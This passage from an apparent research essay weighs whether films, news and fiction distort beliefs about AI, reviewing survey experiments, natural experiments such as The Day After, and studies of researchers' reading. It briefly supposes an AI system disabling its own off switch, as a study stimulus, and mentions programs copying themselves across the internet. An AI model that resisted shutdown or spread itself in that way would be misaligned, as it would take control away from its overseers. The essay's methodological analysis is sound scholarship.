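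The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the other groups with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people assigned to an article were removed. Those who remained were presumably more patient, and may have had different opinions about AI for that reason. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer, since the same rule applied to both. They differed by 1.2 points, a large gap for a few minutes' reading.

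The risks article also made people more supportive of federal regulation of AI and less trusting of science in general. The benefits article changed neither attitude. This fits the common worry that bad news has more influence than good news, but the researchers tested only one article of each kind, and the negative one may simply have been more persuasive.

Expert forecasts about jobs had much less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. The forecasts hardly changed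 these estimates or people's support for policies such as retraining. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable.

Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". But if the 2060 forecast worried people more because it was more credible, readers were roughly following Bayes' rule by giving less weight to a source they didn't trust. They may have been wrong to distrust it, but they didn't simply believe whatever they read.

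### Humanlike language

Many critics blame distorted beliefs about AI on the habit of describing machines as if they were people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by editing real articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. For example, where one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. The four groups had 718 participants in total, after the exclusion of people who failed a reading test.

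The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that compare how probable the whole set of data is if a text has an effect with how probable it is if the text has none. On 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, the combined data favoured no difference between the two styles. The result was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. A single exposure seems to do very little, though critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" can still argue that the effects of such language add up over years.

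Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that one sitting could change people's minds. Afterwards, readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less faith in safety testing (about 37). The result for loss of human control, the belief closest to the packet's subject, was inconclusive.

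Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, but did not compare these readers with the other groups. This matters most for safety testing, because they asked one set of questions about it before reading and a different set after, always in the same order. If the later questions attracted gloomier answers, confidence in safety testing would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The other four groups answered the same two sets, so comparing the Doomsday readers with them would show whether this happened. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because it was so strong and came from a single question.

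### Terminator pictures and killer robots

Yann LeCun and the Future of Life Institute objected to pictures of Terminators in the news. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested such pictures on 1,936 American adults in March 2020 (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither. With the text, people saw no picture, an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly real robots, or a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous machine from the *Avengers* films.

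On average, the pictures had no significant effect on support for AI, which Bingaman and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 4. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 points fairly reliably, so any general effect of the Terminator on support was probably small. The sentences had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, but neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence.

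The pictures seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the smart speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This 0.48-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because with 16 combinations of about 120 people each, chance alone would usually leave the highest and lowest averages some 0.3 points apart. Still, text and picture matched most obviously in these two combinations, and the overall test of whether the picture's effect depended on the text was significant. Putting a Terminator above a frightening story may therefore make it slightly more frightening, but there is less reason to think that the picture would spoil a cheerful story about medical software.

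Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have deliberately used the language of films by calling these weapons "killer robots". Critics accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study, described in Good Authority. They surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". The phrase did not increase opposition to the weapons, and Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey.

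Before asking about the weapons, Young and Carpenter also asked half of the participants which science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards. Horstmann and Krämer's survey of fictional robots lacked this check on question order. Answering the science fiction question first made no significant difference across the whole sample, but it strengthened opposition to the weapons among the keenest fans, who were more opposed anyway.

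The study randomised the order of the questions but not who was a fan, so only the effect of the reminder is experimental. Fans were also a small part of the sample, and small subgroups often produce striking results that later studies fail to repeat. If the result is right, reminders of films mostly affect people who have seen many of them.

### Stories about one person

Stories usually follow a few characters, while reports can describe millions of people. For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether focusing on individuals makes stories about AI more frightening, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the results. Ward and collaborators wrote two versions of short accounts of biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version was about a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale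 of the problem. They gave one account to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured concern about AI before and after.

Concern rose after every account. No control group read about something else, so part of this rise might have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or from answering the same questions twice. But participants were randomly assigned to read about a victim or to read statistics, and the accounts of victims raised concern by about 0.06 points more, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Readers also found the accounts of victims more vivid, and in a statistical analysis vividness accounted for nearly all of the difference. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the researchers didn't randomise vividness separately.

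Ward's comparison bears on distortion more directly than most of these experiments. One victim's experience is poor evidence of how common a harm is, and statistics are much better. If people were weighing evidence about the size of a problem, statistics with large numbers should generally have moved them at least as much as a single victim, but the single victim had slightly more influence. However, people were reporting concern, which can reasonably include sympathy, and nobody asked them how many victims they expected.

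In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people write a story about their own lives in a possible future while an AI suggests the next few words. They tested it in two preregistered experiments, neither about the risks of AI. In one, with 1,007 participants, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, those using it wrote about an attack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

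Each experiment had two control groups. One read a professionally written story on the same issue, which was likely to create a similar demand effect. The other used the writing system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which showed the effect of writing alone. People who wrote about their own lives felt closer to the issue, by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the readers and 0.8 to 0.9 compared with those who wrote about something irrelevant.

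Their opinions about policy did not always follow. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations compared with the two control groups, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller increase was not significant. These figures imply that people who read a moving story about a girl cured of cancer were no keener on funding science than people who wrote about celebrities. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions about science funding were already more settled because the news had covered it far more. In that experiment, the effect on opinions appeared only among people who knew little about the subject.

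If the same is true of beliefs about AI, a story should have changed them more in 2015, when few people had an opinion, than it would now. A story could also make a catastrophe feel close without making it seem more likely. One participant found the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. On a probability question with a standard deviation of 25, that is nearly six percentage points, so a similar experiment could easily miss a smaller change in people's expectations.

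### An audience without a control group

Randomising who attends a public lecture is hard, so organisers often ask the audience the same questions before and after instead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such survey, from an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

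About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the ranges were wide and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

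The event very probably caused the rise, because the two surveys were little more than an hour apart and the audience had no time to watch a film or read the news in between. But the surveys can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of his manner, the mood of the room or a wish to please the speaker, although people answered anonymously. They also can't show whether views changed among the 40 people who answered only the first survey or the 24 who answered only the second. Some of the 40 may have left because they were unimpressed.

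The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate was above 50% before anyone spoke, while the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. People who attend an event for a book with that title may be easier to persuade than the public, or harder, since many of them already gave high estimates. Among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but that group is too small to show anything about experts.

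Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of real belief updating. It probably is, but a listener misled by a charming speaker will also feel more confident. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The organisers could have improved the test simply by randomly assigning each person to answer either before or after the talk, then comparing the two groups. Nobody would have answered twice, so a wish to look consistent could not have affected the result.

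### Facts learned from fiction

None of the experiments on AI used a whole film or novel. The best-developed research on what people learn from fiction concerns ordinary facts. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), participants read short stories containing information about the real world and later took a general knowledge test. When a story contains a mistake, such as giving St Petersburg as the capital of Russia, some readers repeat it in the test. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) describes this as a robust effect that occurs even when the mistakes contradict well-known facts.

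Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested participants' knowledge two weeks before giving them the stories, so the researchers knew which facts each person had got right. Some people who had known that Edison invented the light bulb still repeated a story's claim that it was Franklin.

Warnings don't help much either. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio reported in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) that students relied on stories just as much when told in advance that the stories might contain errors. Making the stories easier, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference. In a later study, *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, people given more time to read repeated more errors. Making readers check for errors after every sentence did help, but they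 still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's view that people draw on fiction even when they know it is fiction, but it is mainly evidence about background details. Readers know that a novel's plot is invented, but it is sensible for them to trust its background details, because a novelist who invents a murder in Moscow will usually still get the capital of Russia right. The research therefore gives more reason to worry about incidental claims in AI films, such as how machines learn or whether a program can copy itself across the internet, than about the claim that machines will revolt.

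Stories can also change opinions on questions whose answers can't be looked up. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) combined 37 results from 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. In an experiment with two equal groups, this corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, or eight to nine points on a probability question with a standard deviation of 25. An effect of that size on beliefs about AI would be easy to detect. The average covers many subjects and both true and fictional stories, and the evidence on whether fiction has a different effect was mixed.

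According to one theory, people are easier to persuade when a story is set somewhere remote, because they check its claims less carefully. If so, AI films would be especially persuasive, since most are set in the future. In 1997, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis reported that students accepted doubtful claims from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999) repeated the experiment. Readers again became more likely to accept what the characters said, but the setting made no difference.

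### How long the effects last

The AI experiments don't show whether what people read or see changes their beliefs for years or only briefly, because researchers questioned them soon afterwards. Nearly all research on fiction and belief has also looked at short-term effects, according to *Our House of Cards*, a paper on political fiction.

In a well-known experiment, Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated story. The story with the claims influenced beliefs more after two weeks than it had immediately. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and usually explain that people remember a claim but forget why they distrusted it. Someone who leaves the cinema thinking "that was only a film" might later remember the claim that computers can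 rewrite their own goals but forget that it came from a film.

If the finding holds for AI films, all the experiments that question people immediately underestimate the films' influence. But 81 people are too few to establish it. Two groups of 40 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations. If different people answer at each time, detecting growth as large as the original effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing sleeper effects in other research on persuasion.

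A larger body of evidence compares stories with non-narrative messages. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, all of which made this comparison, with 2,834 people questioned immediately and 2,459 questioned later. The comparison is a good way to test whether stories keep an advantage over plain arguments. It can't show whether a story's own effect has grown, because the advantage would also grow if people forgot the argument faster.

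Repetition may matter more than how long the effect of a single story lasts. In an experiment with about 600 people, participants saw some statements twice, between a few minutes and a month apart. They judged the repeated statements truer than new ones at every interval, though the difference shrank as the interval grew. This gives some support to cultivation, since films about AI repeat the same few ideas. It also suggests that the effect of each repetition fades, so people would have to keep encountering an idea for its influence to last.

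### Influence and error

A text that changes people's beliefs may make them better informed. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several short definitions of AI. After reading the two most effective ones, participants better understood that AI finds patterns in data and focused less on AI as a conscious being. An experimenter who recorded only whether beliefs about AI had changed could not distinguish the effect of these definitions from that of the frightening headlines. The extinction headlines might also have informed readers who had not known that many AI researchers take the danger seriously.

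Even without knowing the true probability of an AI catastrophe, researchers can look for mistakes in how people use evidence by giving them the same text and varying what they are told about its source. For example, two groups could read an account of an AI system disabling its own off switch, with one group told that it came from an accident report and the other that a novelist made it up. A real accident is much better evidence of danger than an invented one, so the first group should change its beliefs about the danger more. If both groups changed their beliefs equally, the second group would probably be treating fiction as a report.

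They could also argue that the story had brought to mind a danger they had never considered. To test this, a third group could read one sentence that mentions the danger without telling a story. If the novelist's readers ended up well above the third group, the idea of the danger alone could not explain the difference. The story would also have to contain no argument that readers could check for themselves. Detecting differences of three percentage points would require about 1,090 people in each group, or some 3,300 in total, fewer than the 4,800 whom Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their last experiment.

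## Film releases, older technologies and other countries as comparison cases

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with or without *The Terminator*, but they can sometimes use natural experiments, in which an accident of timing or geography changes what people see for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Suppose a film about an AI disaster opens on a weekend when a storm has closed every cinema in one city, while the cinemas in a similar city stay open. If opinions about AI in the two cities differ afterwards, the film is a likely reason, because the storm had nothing to do with anyone's views on AI.

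Most films open everywhere at once, and people choose whether to see them. An analyst can compare viewers before and after the film, but something else may have happened in the meantime. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't solve the problem either, because the two groups may always have differed. A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons:

effect = (viewers after − viewers before) − (non-viewers after − non-viewers before)

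Suppose viewers' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 10% to 16% in the month of the film's release. Non-viewers' average rises from 14% to 17%, because a real AI accident was in the news that month. Comparing only the final figures would suggest that the film lowered estimates by one point, while looking only at viewers would suggest that it raised them by six. The formula subtracts the non-viewers' three-point rise from the viewers' six-point rise, which gives an estimated effect of three points.

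This estimate is right only if viewers and non-viewers would have changed by the same amount without the film. If viewers were mostly technology enthusiasts who follow AI news closely, the accident may have affected them more than non-viewers. Surveying both groups several times before the release would show whether their opinions usually move together. Non-viewers may also hear about the film from friends. If that accounted for one of their three points, the film moved viewers by four points, while the formula gives only three.

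### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its survivors in Kansas. About 100 million people, more than half of American adults, watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives feared it would cause hysteria. Doctors in the anti-nuclear movement cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

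Opinions about policy hardly changed. A George Washington University poll found support for a freeze unchanged after the broadcast. In another poll, more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and they thought nuclear war less likely. Overpeck describes two families followed by a television news programme. Both thought the film argued for disarmament, but one called it propaganda and the other thought it was a necessary shock to the complacent. Two families are too few to generalise from, but opposing reactions like theirs would cancel out in a poll.

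The film also had little room to increase support for a nuclear freeze, which some polls had already put at 80% in 1982. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945, a period that included the Cuban Missile Crisis. The main exception was that the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70%. A Gallup poll taken just as the film came out put that share at 69%, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, so most people already believed the film's main message.

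Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found substantial effects by asking about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one and felt less able to help prevent one. Their estimates of the probability of nuclear war also changed. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

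Many of these changes appeared among non-viewers as well as viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to the film's impact. If they were right, a difference-in-differences analysis would have subtracted much of that impact by treating non-viewers as unaffected. But both groups had also lived through the same tense weeks of the Cold War. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have depressed people who had never heard of the film.

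Reagan, who had asked about *WarGames* earlier that year, wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed". He ordered faster research on missile defence, but Overpeck found no immediate effect of the film on Reagan's foreign policy.

### An ice age in the cinema

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and abruptly starts a new ice age. Researchers in at least three countries studied the film's audiences.

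Leiserowitz used the US release of *The Day After Tomorrow* as a natural experiment, which he describes in an essay of the same name. He ran national surveys a week before the film opened, three weeks after and four months after. The second survey, reported in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), included extra viewers so that he could compare them with non-viewers. Global warming concerned 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to expect it to cause more intense weather. These differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors, but he doesn't say in the essay whether they lasted four months.

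About 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised national concern by only about one point. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of 1,000 people each is about four points, so flat polls in 2004 would have shown little about the film's effect on viewers. *The Day After* reached more than half of adults, so an effect of that size on viewers would have moved national opinion by five or six points. The flat polls of 1983 are therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on support for a freeze.

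The American comparison has two weaknesses. Leiserowitz and a colleague later found that traffic to websites about global warming increased from ten days before the release until 19 days after it. The first survey fell within this period, so the publicity may already have affected the answers. More seriously, the second survey reached viewers only after they had seen the film, and they may have been more concerned than other people before seeing it.

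German data suggest this is a real possibility. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) surveyed 1,118 people at cinemas in six cities immediately before and after they saw the film. Beforehand, 91% thought climate change was very or rather probable. In a representative survey of Germans that year, 85% were totally or rather convinced that it would happen. The questions differed slightly, but if a gap of about six points also existed in the United States before people saw the film, it would account for roughly half the difference Leiserowitz found, unless his controls had already removed it.

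The share of German viewers who called climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% after the film. Of the 1,103 people who answered both times, 310 chose a lower probability the second time, 119 a higher one and 674 the same one. Careless answering is a poor explanation, because it should raise answers about as often as it lowers them. Reusswig and colleagues suggested that viewers had expected slow warming in distant places, and became less sure of climate change when the film presented it as a sudden ice age in New York. Most of those who became less sure only moved from "very" to "rather" probable, and they did not become less willing to act.

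Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found a similar pattern among 301 filmgoers in the English city of Norwich. Their concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale after the film, but they thought themselves slightly less likely to experience it in their lifetimes (down from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale). Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not change significantly, so the rise in concern about climate change was probably not just a result of answering the same questions twice. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither.

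Neither the German nor the British researchers questioned people who hadn't seen the film. But they asked the same people twice within a few hours, which left little time for other news to change anyone's mind, so their results are better evidence of the film's immediate effect than the American comparison.

There is less evidence on how long the effect lasted. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some viewers about four weeks later. Of the 99 who answered the question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 straight after it and 33 a month later. Most of the drop therefore lasted, at least in this small group of volunteers. Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 viewers after a month, and one viewer said that "the feelings fade" in everyday life.

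Beliefs about climate change, unlike beliefs about an AI takeover, can be checked against good independent evidence. Global warming was already under way in 2004, so the Germans who became less sure of it became less accurate. American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that warming could cause a new ice age, which Reusswig and colleagues rated as very improbable or false. But they were also more likely to be concerned about global warming, which is a real problem. The film could therefore have made the same viewer better informed about one thing and worse informed about another.

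The British results also show that a film can increase concern about a danger while making the danger seem less likely. A film about a robot army might do the same for AI, as the Future of Life Institute fears.

### A film and an accident

In *The China Syndrome*, a television reporter witnesses an accident at a nuclear power station whose managers want to hide its faults. The film opened in the United States on 16 March 1979, twelve days before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A summary on Grantome of Leiserowitz's research grant cites *The China Syndrome* and *Jaws* as examples of films that powerfully influenced how people see risks. *The China Syndrome* may have had that influence, but the accident followed so soon after its release that it is very hard to separate the film's effect from the accident's.

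Suppose opposition to nuclear power rose by ten points among viewers that spring and by eight points among everyone else. The formula would attribute two points to the film. But some people presumably bought tickets because the accident had frightened them, and their fear would look like an effect of the film. The film may also have made viewers more alarmed by news of the accident. In that case, part of the increase required both the film and the accident, and subtraction can't separate their effects.

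To separate the film's effect on beliefs from the accident's, an analyst would need interviews from the twelve days between the film's release and the accident, or from countries where the film opened much later. The distinction matters for judging distortion because the accident, unlike the film's plot, was real evidence about reactor safety.

Overpeck reports that Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, got the idea for *The Day After* from seeing *The China Syndrome*, so the two films were not independent warnings about nuclear technology.

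### Japan, the West and everywhere else

Comparing countries with different films might reveal an effect that everybody in one country shares. The usual example is Japan, where children grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot who fights for peace, while Americans grew up with the Terminator. People often conclude that this is why the Japanese like robots and Westerners fear them.

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. They asked respondents which kinds of stories about military AI had most influenced their thinking. In all four countries, the most common answer was stories in which AI gives a country smarter weapons. Stories of a machine uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where they had little influence. About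 a third of Japanese respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% of Indians.

This fits the usual contrast, but Japanese respondents were still overwhelmingly negative about military AI. In earlier polls by the research company Ipsos, which Bode and colleagues cite, 59% of Japanese respondents and 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Japanese opposition evidently didn't depend on the Terminator. Several respondents said they were simply against war. People can also fear armed robots but welcome hospital robots, so the survey is a poor test of attitudes to robots in general.

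India is a harder case for the idea that frightening films make a frightened public. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works from popular culture, often *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, which have uprising plots like those of English-language films. Yet Indians were the least worried about AI in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, who questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They asked what feelings came to mind when people heard the phrase "artificial intelligence", and sorted the answers into groups. They also asked those who had heard of AI whether it would be mostly good for society:

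| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Mostly good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% |
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% |

South Koreans were half as likely as Americans to give a worried answer, but they were also the least likely of all to give an excited one. These figures don't support a simple division between a fearful West and an enthusiastic East, though the survey didn't include Japan. South Koreans more often called AI useful or futuristic, and 60% said its effects could be good or bad depending on what happens. Kelley and colleagues linked this to how familiar the technology already was in South Korea.

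Wealth, rather than films, could explain the differences. Brazil, India and Nigeria were the poorest of the eight countries and also the most optimistic. People in a fast-growing economy may expect more from any new technology, whatever they watch. Governments also differ in how they promote AI and in their military policies. Some Japanese respondents mentioned their country's pacifist constitution when they wrote about AI weapons. Eight countries are too few to separate the effect of films from all these other factors.

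The surveys may not have reached comparable people. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, and their Indian sample was 70% male with an average age of 30. They warn that Indian panels are known for giving socially desirable answers. Bode and colleagues gave their Indian respondents the questions in English, which excluded people who couldn't read it.

Differences in translation and in how people answer surveys also make countries harder to compare. "Worrying" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. Kelley and colleagues agreed on standard translations, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Japanese respondents often chose "unsure", which Bode and colleagues suggest may partly reflect a tendency among East Asians to avoid extreme answers in surveys. A Japanese person and an American with the same opinion could therefore give different answers.

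Bode and colleagues also asked directly whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating military AI. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% in Japan were unsure. These answers may be unreliable, because people often don't know where their opinions came from.

Comparing how opinions change would avoid some of these problems. If a film opened in France in March and in Japan in September, researchers could measure how much French opinion changed between February and April and subtract the change in Japan over the same months. Lasting differences in wealth, language and ways of answering surveys would mostly cancel out. News that affected only one country could still distort the result.

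### What a study of an AI film would need

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind about a recent AI film, documentary or bestselling book. Kestin and Soares's surveys at Harvard come closest, but they measured the effect of a public event about a book and had no comparison group.

Researchers would have to start before the film's publicity did, probably months before its release. They would ask a large panel of people how likely they thought several outcomes were, including an AI takeover, large job losses and major medical advances. They would also ask about dangers unrelated to AI, as Lowe and colleagues did, to check whether people had simply become gloomier. They would also ask whether people planned to see the film, because those who planned to but missed it through illness, work or bad weather would make a better comparison group than people who were never interested.

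The researchers would interview everyone again a week, a month and six months after the release, and use tickets or streaming records to check who had watched the film. They would also need to ask non-viewers what they had heard about it, and keep a record of AI news so that they could identify any real event, like the Three Mile Island accident, that might also have changed people's beliefs.

If one person in ten sees the film, the sample would need about 3,100 people to reliably detect a three-point effect, on the same assumptions as for a randomised experiment (a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7). For a documentary that one person in fifty sees, the sample would need about 14,000 people, so recruiting extra people who say they plan to watch it would be cheaper.

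## Whether fiction shapes what researchers, officials and forecasters expect

Critics also claim that fiction has misled the people who build AI, regulate it or forecast its future. Hanna and Bender (2025), who host a podcast about AI hype, devoted an episode to how science fiction has influenced AI's boosters. Critics likewise say that *The Terminator* has influenced researchers who fear an AI takeover.

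Fiction could affect who becomes an expert, which questions experts study, and what probabilities they give. Only the last of these would be a change in their priors. For example, a woman who became a roboticist because she read Isaac Asimov's robot stories at twelve might give the same probability of an AI catastrophe as she would have if a mathematics teacher had steered her into the field.

Fiction can also change average expert opinion by influencing who becomes an AI researcher, even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose half of all computing students put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 20%. A popular film about a lovable robot then draws three times as many of the first group as of the second into AI research. The average estimate would be 6.5% among the new researchers, compared with 11% among the students.

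### Twenty researchers and their books

*What AI researchers read* reports a pilot study in which Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a role in research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies that AI might lead to.

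*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction's influence on researchers. One researcher said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, but hadn't given them their ideas about networks. Another named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to go into cognitive robotics. A third worked at a centre with communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Several used films such as *The Terminator* when talking to the public, sometimes to explain what their work was not like.

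The last of the six areas is the most closely related to expectations. Researchers mentioned Banks's *Culture* novels, and the lives of the Bloomsbury group as a model for a world without work. But someone can imagine such a world in detail and still think it unlikely. None of the six areas covers changes in the probabilities researchers give.

Twenty interviews can show that an influence exists, but not how common it is. If ten of the twenty had said that a novel drew them into AI, the true share in the field could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, even if the twenty were a random sample. If none had said so, the true share could still be as high as 14%. The interviews also had no comparison group. To show that Asimov's stories lead people into robotics, researchers would need to know how many of his readers went into other fields.

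People may also be wrong about what influenced them. For *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, Fleischmann and Templeton interviewed 14 people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center about why they chose their careers. Science fiction was one of ten groups of influences, along with the space race, the job market, family and the night sky. Fleischmann and Templeton warned that such influences are often impossible to separate. An engineer who grew up with both *Star Trek* and the Moon landings can't easily tell which one influenced their choice of career.

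In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used papers left by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature played an influential role in his life and work. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Evidence that literature influenced his work doesn't show that it led him to this prediction, because he might have predicted the same thing without it.

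### References in computing papers

Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, complained that the evidence on how computer scientists use fiction was mostly anecdotal. Counting references in published papers is more systematic. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched for six spellings of "science fiction" in 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. Of the 83 papers they found, 31 mentioned it only trivially, for example as a genre in a film recommendation system. The other 52 are about 0.9% of all the papers searched, and only ten were mainly about robots or AI.

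Some of these papers do show that fiction influenced what researchers studied. One team invented a way of folding the space on a screen and credited Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which ships cross the galaxy by folding space. But a reference to a frightening film may have nothing to do with the researchers' own thinking. One of the 52 papers describes interviews with 22 spectators at a Go match between a human and a machine, and it was the spectators who mentioned Skynet and HAL.

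For *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019), Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues searched a larger library for the names of 18 famous fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017, and most of the mentions were neutral or utopian. This is some evidence that computer scientists are not preoccupied with killer robots, although researchers who fear them have little reason to say so in a paper on an unrelated topic such as voice control.

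For his dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) searched an engineering library for "science fiction" and examined a random sample of 500 of the 1,647 publications he found. He concluded that science fiction was a niche topic, appearing mainly in opinion pieces and most often as a source of inspiration.

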